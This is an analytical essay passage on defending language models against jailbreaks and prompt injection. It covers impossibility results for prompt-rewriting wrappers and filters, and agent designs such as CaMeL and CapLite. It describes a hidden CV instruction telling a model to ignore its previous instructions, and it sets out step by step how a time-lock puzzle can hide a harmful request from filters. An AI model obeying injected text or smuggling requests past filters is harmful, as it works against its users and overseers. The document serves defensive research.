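Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one obstacle. Suppose a blurred picture could show either a bus, which is a familiar class, or a tram, which is not. The best policy is to label such pictures "bus" if trams will be rare and to refuse if they will be common. The training data contain no trams, so they give no information about how common trams will be, and no single rule learned from them can be close to the best in both cases. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, and argue that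 these may hold in some practical settings. PQ learning avoids the difficulty by giving the learner the unlabelled test inputs.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Tom Brown and colleagues including Carlini and Goodfellow, describes a contest in which classifiers may decline to answer. A defender submits a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and still labels most ordinary pictures. An attacker may submit any picture that people would agree clearly shows a bird or a bicycle, which rules out static. The attacker wins if the classifier confidently gives the wrong label.

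The organisers planned to open the contest only after defenders had conclusively beaten a set of fixed attacks in a warm-up round. Rejectron's guarantee would not help defenders in the contest, because they have to submit their classifier before the attacker chooses a picture, and they lose if it makes a single confident mistake.

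## Language models, which accept any text as input

The contest over birds and bicycles depended on people agreeing about what a picture shows, but people often disagree about what a language model should output. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time, choosing tokens according to their probabilities.

Attackers exploit language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that makes the model produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making explosives. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into material that the model reads for the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model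 to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

### What changes when the input is text

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. Two of its four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had already broken many defences for image classifiers.

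An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a token slightly, because tokens are discrete. The gradient still shows how to change the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but the changed numbers usually don't match any token. The attacker therefore has to try whole tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10^100 ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

No loss function measures harm, so automated attacks often maximise the probability that the answer begins with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that". The rest of the answer may still be harmless. Rando and colleagues describe these automated searches as close to random, and cite work from 2024 in which people found stronger attacks than programs did.

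When automated search for attacks is weak, the defender loses much of the benefit of adversarial training. People still get past safeguards with role play, long conversations and social engineering, and the defender can't run people inside a training loop as Mądry and colleagues ran PGD. A failed automated attack is also even weaker evidence of safety than it was for images.

Text also has no agreed equivalent of the norm ball, which limits changes to an image so that its correct label stays the same. A model should never give instructions for making explosives, so a jailbreaker can write any prompt and that output will still be an error. Limiting the number of changed words wouldn't keep the correct response the same, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse what the model should do.

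"Harmful" has no exact definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers may be able to fool the judge, and a defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. Human judges also struggle, because non-experts can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

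Every string is a valid input to a language model. The designer of an image classifier can hope to exclude static, but people send language models poems, program code and misspelt questions in many languages, and expect useful answers. A model that refused unfamiliar text would lose much of its value, so the coverage argument applies fully to language models.

Some researchers think that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. An image classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole while never giving that answer for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless, which makes it hard to define what counts as giving the information away or to test that a model never does. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little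 improvement in the worst case. They also note that designers have overestimated the robustness of several published safeguards.

### Wrappers that rewrite prompts

Many safeguards process the prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which replace each prompt x with another prompt D(x). A score f(x) measures how far the model's behaviour on x departs from what its developers want, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

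- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that f is also continuous, that some prompts score below τ and others above it, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it is all in one piece.

To see the idea of the proof, suppose that prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 is not safe because its score is not below the threshold. In any connected space, the safe region likewise has an edge point that doesn't belong to it, and a continuous wrapper that leaves all safe prompts unchanged must also leave that point unchanged.

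This conclusion applies only to prompts exactly at the threshold. In the example, the wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and never lets through a score above 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

A stronger theorem identifies prompts that stay above the threshold, but it needs more assumptions. Let z be an edge point that the wrapper leaves unchanged, and suppose that the wrapper increases the distance between two prompts by a factor of at most K. It can then move a prompt at distance δ from z by at most (K + 1)δ. If each unit of movement changes the score by at most ℓ, the wrapper can lower the score by at most

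ℓ(K + 1)δ.

Any prompt whose score exceeds τ by more than this remains unsafe. For Llama-3-8B and a hypothetical wrapper, Bhatt and colleagues take K and ℓ to be about 1 and estimate that the score rises by about 5 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. A prompt 0.1 from z in that direction starts 0.5 above τ, and the wrapper can lower its score by at most 0.2.

The assumption nearly contains the conclusion, because ℓ describes how effectively the wrapper lowers the score. If a wrapper moves prompts in the direction that lowers the score fastest, ℓ is large and the theorem gives no prediction.

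### Text is not continuous

The space of possible texts isn't connected. No prompt lies halfway between two prompts that differ in one token, so the argument that runs from 0.4999 to 0.5 has no direct counterpart for text. Bhatt and colleagues respond that one can always draw a continuous score through a finite set of observed prompts, and that the theorem holds for every such extension. But the edge point may be one of the points added between the real prompts, and those points don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

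They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which any complete wrapper that preserves utility must turn two different prompts into the same one. The wrapper changes an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u) and leaves D(u) unchanged, so both end up as D(u). This is a minor problem for the defender, since the wrapper is meant to replace attacks with something harmless. Anyone who wants to detect attacks just has to look at the prompts before the wrapper changes them.

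The main theorem does not apply to a filter that can refuse prompts outright. In the numerical example, such a filter can pass everything below 0.5 and replace everything else with 0, which stands for a harmless prompt. This filter preserves utility and is complete, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues give this counterexample and exclude blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and changes to the model's training from their claims.

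Their own simulation shows how much the exception matters. They scored prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirectly each one asked for something unsafe and how much authority it claimed. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. A discontinuous wrapper that could move a prompt by up to eight cells left none unsafe.

But that wrapper had access to the scores on the grid. A real filter has to work out which prompts are unsafe, and the trilemma doesn't address how hard this is.

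### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study this difficulty. Their main theorem is that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models attackers can easily write harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. They consider such fast filters the realistic case, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and would itself need to be made safe.

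A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In a version that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the solver gets a number r and the product n of two secret primes. The solver must square r, keep the remainder after division by n, and then do the same to each result, for t squarings in total. With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 5, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4.

Someone who knows that the primes are 3 and 11 can take a shortcut. Dividing 2^5 = 32 by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 leaves a remainder of 12, and dividing 2^12 = 4,096 by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the same answer. If t is a billion and each prime has about 300 digits, the shortcut takes around 3,000 multiplications. Without the primes, the solver is thought to need a billion squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help.

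The attack uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the request with a key derived from the solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker has a simple language model write an ordinary prompt, but uses these bits wherever the model would choose a word at random. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely, for example, 0 could give "cat" and 1 could give "dog".
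3. The guarded model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

Because the bits look random, the prompt looks like any other prompt from the simple model. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle must either let such prompts through or reject innocent ones about as often as it rejects them. Refusing out-of-distribution inputs doesn't help, because no fast test can tell these prompts from ordinary ones. The obstacle is the filter's limited computing power, as in the optimisation argument, and it remains even if the defender only has to handle ordinary-looking prompts.

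The proof depends on the unproven assumption that nobody can speed up repeated squaring without knowing the primes. A large quantum computer could find the primes. Newer puzzles rely on a different mathematical problem that may withstand quantum computers.

A more serious limitation is that Ball and colleagues construct the model themselves. It searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them, which they admit is contrived. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any existing model is impossible to filter. Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographic weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of over 60 million dollars through Ethereum contracts in 2016. A more ordinary example would be a request written in a cipher that the model can read but a smaller filter cannot.

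Allowing the filter to rewrite prompts doesn't remove the problem. Ball and colleagues show that, for some models, if a watermark can survive a given class of edits, the hidden request can survive them too. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies a text as the output of a particular model. Unlike the trilemma, this result doesn't require the rewriting to be continuous.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter checking the model's answers can fail to tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. In this proof, however, they also construct the standard of harm, making it depend on a message locked inside the answer. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a plan to cut costs that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

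They conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. Their theorems support a narrower claim, that no general method can produce an effective fast filter for every possible model without access to the model's internals.

### Limiting what a bad output can do

A defender can also accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences. This is most useful for agents, which are language models that use tools, for example to read e-mail or make payments. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a system that does this, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

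Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by e-mail. In CaMeL, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and account number, and pays it. A quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns these two values, but it can't use any tools. If the e-mail contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, the instruction can't add a step to the program.

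The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from, and a security policy can block a payment to an account number taken from an untrusted e-mail. This protection doesn't depend on recognising malicious text or on either model resisting it. But it only covers the agent's actions, so hidden text could still make a summary false.

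Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and they found leaks. In a simplified version of one leak, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an e-mail only when the variable is "rich", which reveals the balance. The planning model, which never reads the attacker's text directly, would have to write such a program, but the example shows that the tracking is incomplete.

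Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results unless the program explicitly allows it. The proof does not cover influence on whether the program finishes. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on a set of banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's security policies switched off. Switching them on halves CaMeL's success rate.

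In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) measured the drawbacks of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, the benchmark that the banking tasks come from. AgentDojo also includes simulated office, chat and travel tasks. They used 15 models with publicly available weights and ran 13,935 attacks on each type of agent. The table also includes their own system, CapLite.

| Agent | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
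|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Much of CaMeL's loss comes from programs that don't run. Thirteen of the models have at most 12 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and one model failed to produce a working program in 68 per cent of cases. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a smaller loss with GPT-4o mini, from 48.3 to 35.4 per cent of tasks completed, while the attack success rate fell from 30.7 per cent to zero. CaMeL used about seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

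CapLite uses a model to list the actions that change something, such as payments and messages, before the agent reads any outside material. It doesn't rely on a model to write the program or the security rules. Ordinary code allows an action only if its recipient, amount or other target appears in the user's request or the user confirms it. Injected text can't add an action or redirect one to a target that the user didn't state.

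This holds whatever the model does, so the absence of successful attacks mainly confirms that the code works as designed. The count excludes one attack goal, which is only to make the agent include a sentence in its answer, because CapLite doesn't defend against it. CapLite also doesn't restrict the text of messages, so an attacker might still get false information sent to the right person.

The guarantee also rules out some ordinary requests. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill but doesn't give the account number, CapLite has to ask for confirmation, which the test counted as a failure. Such cases made up 8 to 12 per cent of failures. In 43 per cent of failures, the model's plan left out an action that the task required, so a more capable model might fail less often.

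These designs do little against jailbreaks. When the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making explosives, the code has no later action to block.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

In his post for the NCSC, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way, because both are text from which it predicts the next token. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

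This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof. Training can reduce the risk. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that Meta SecAlign, a model trained for safety, completed about 80 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, while only 1.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. *Kairos* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that defences that work only on text or inside the model either leave the attack rate on AgentDojo near that of an undefended agent or disable the agent. On AgentDyn's own tasks, which require more changes of plan, Meta SecAlign completed 53.4 per cent, and 9.0 per cent of attacks succeeded.

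David C recommends assuming that an attacker can confuse the model and using ordinary code to restrict what it can do. A model reading a message should have only the privileges of the person who sent it, so a model that reads e-mails from strangers should have no access to privileged tools. He advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
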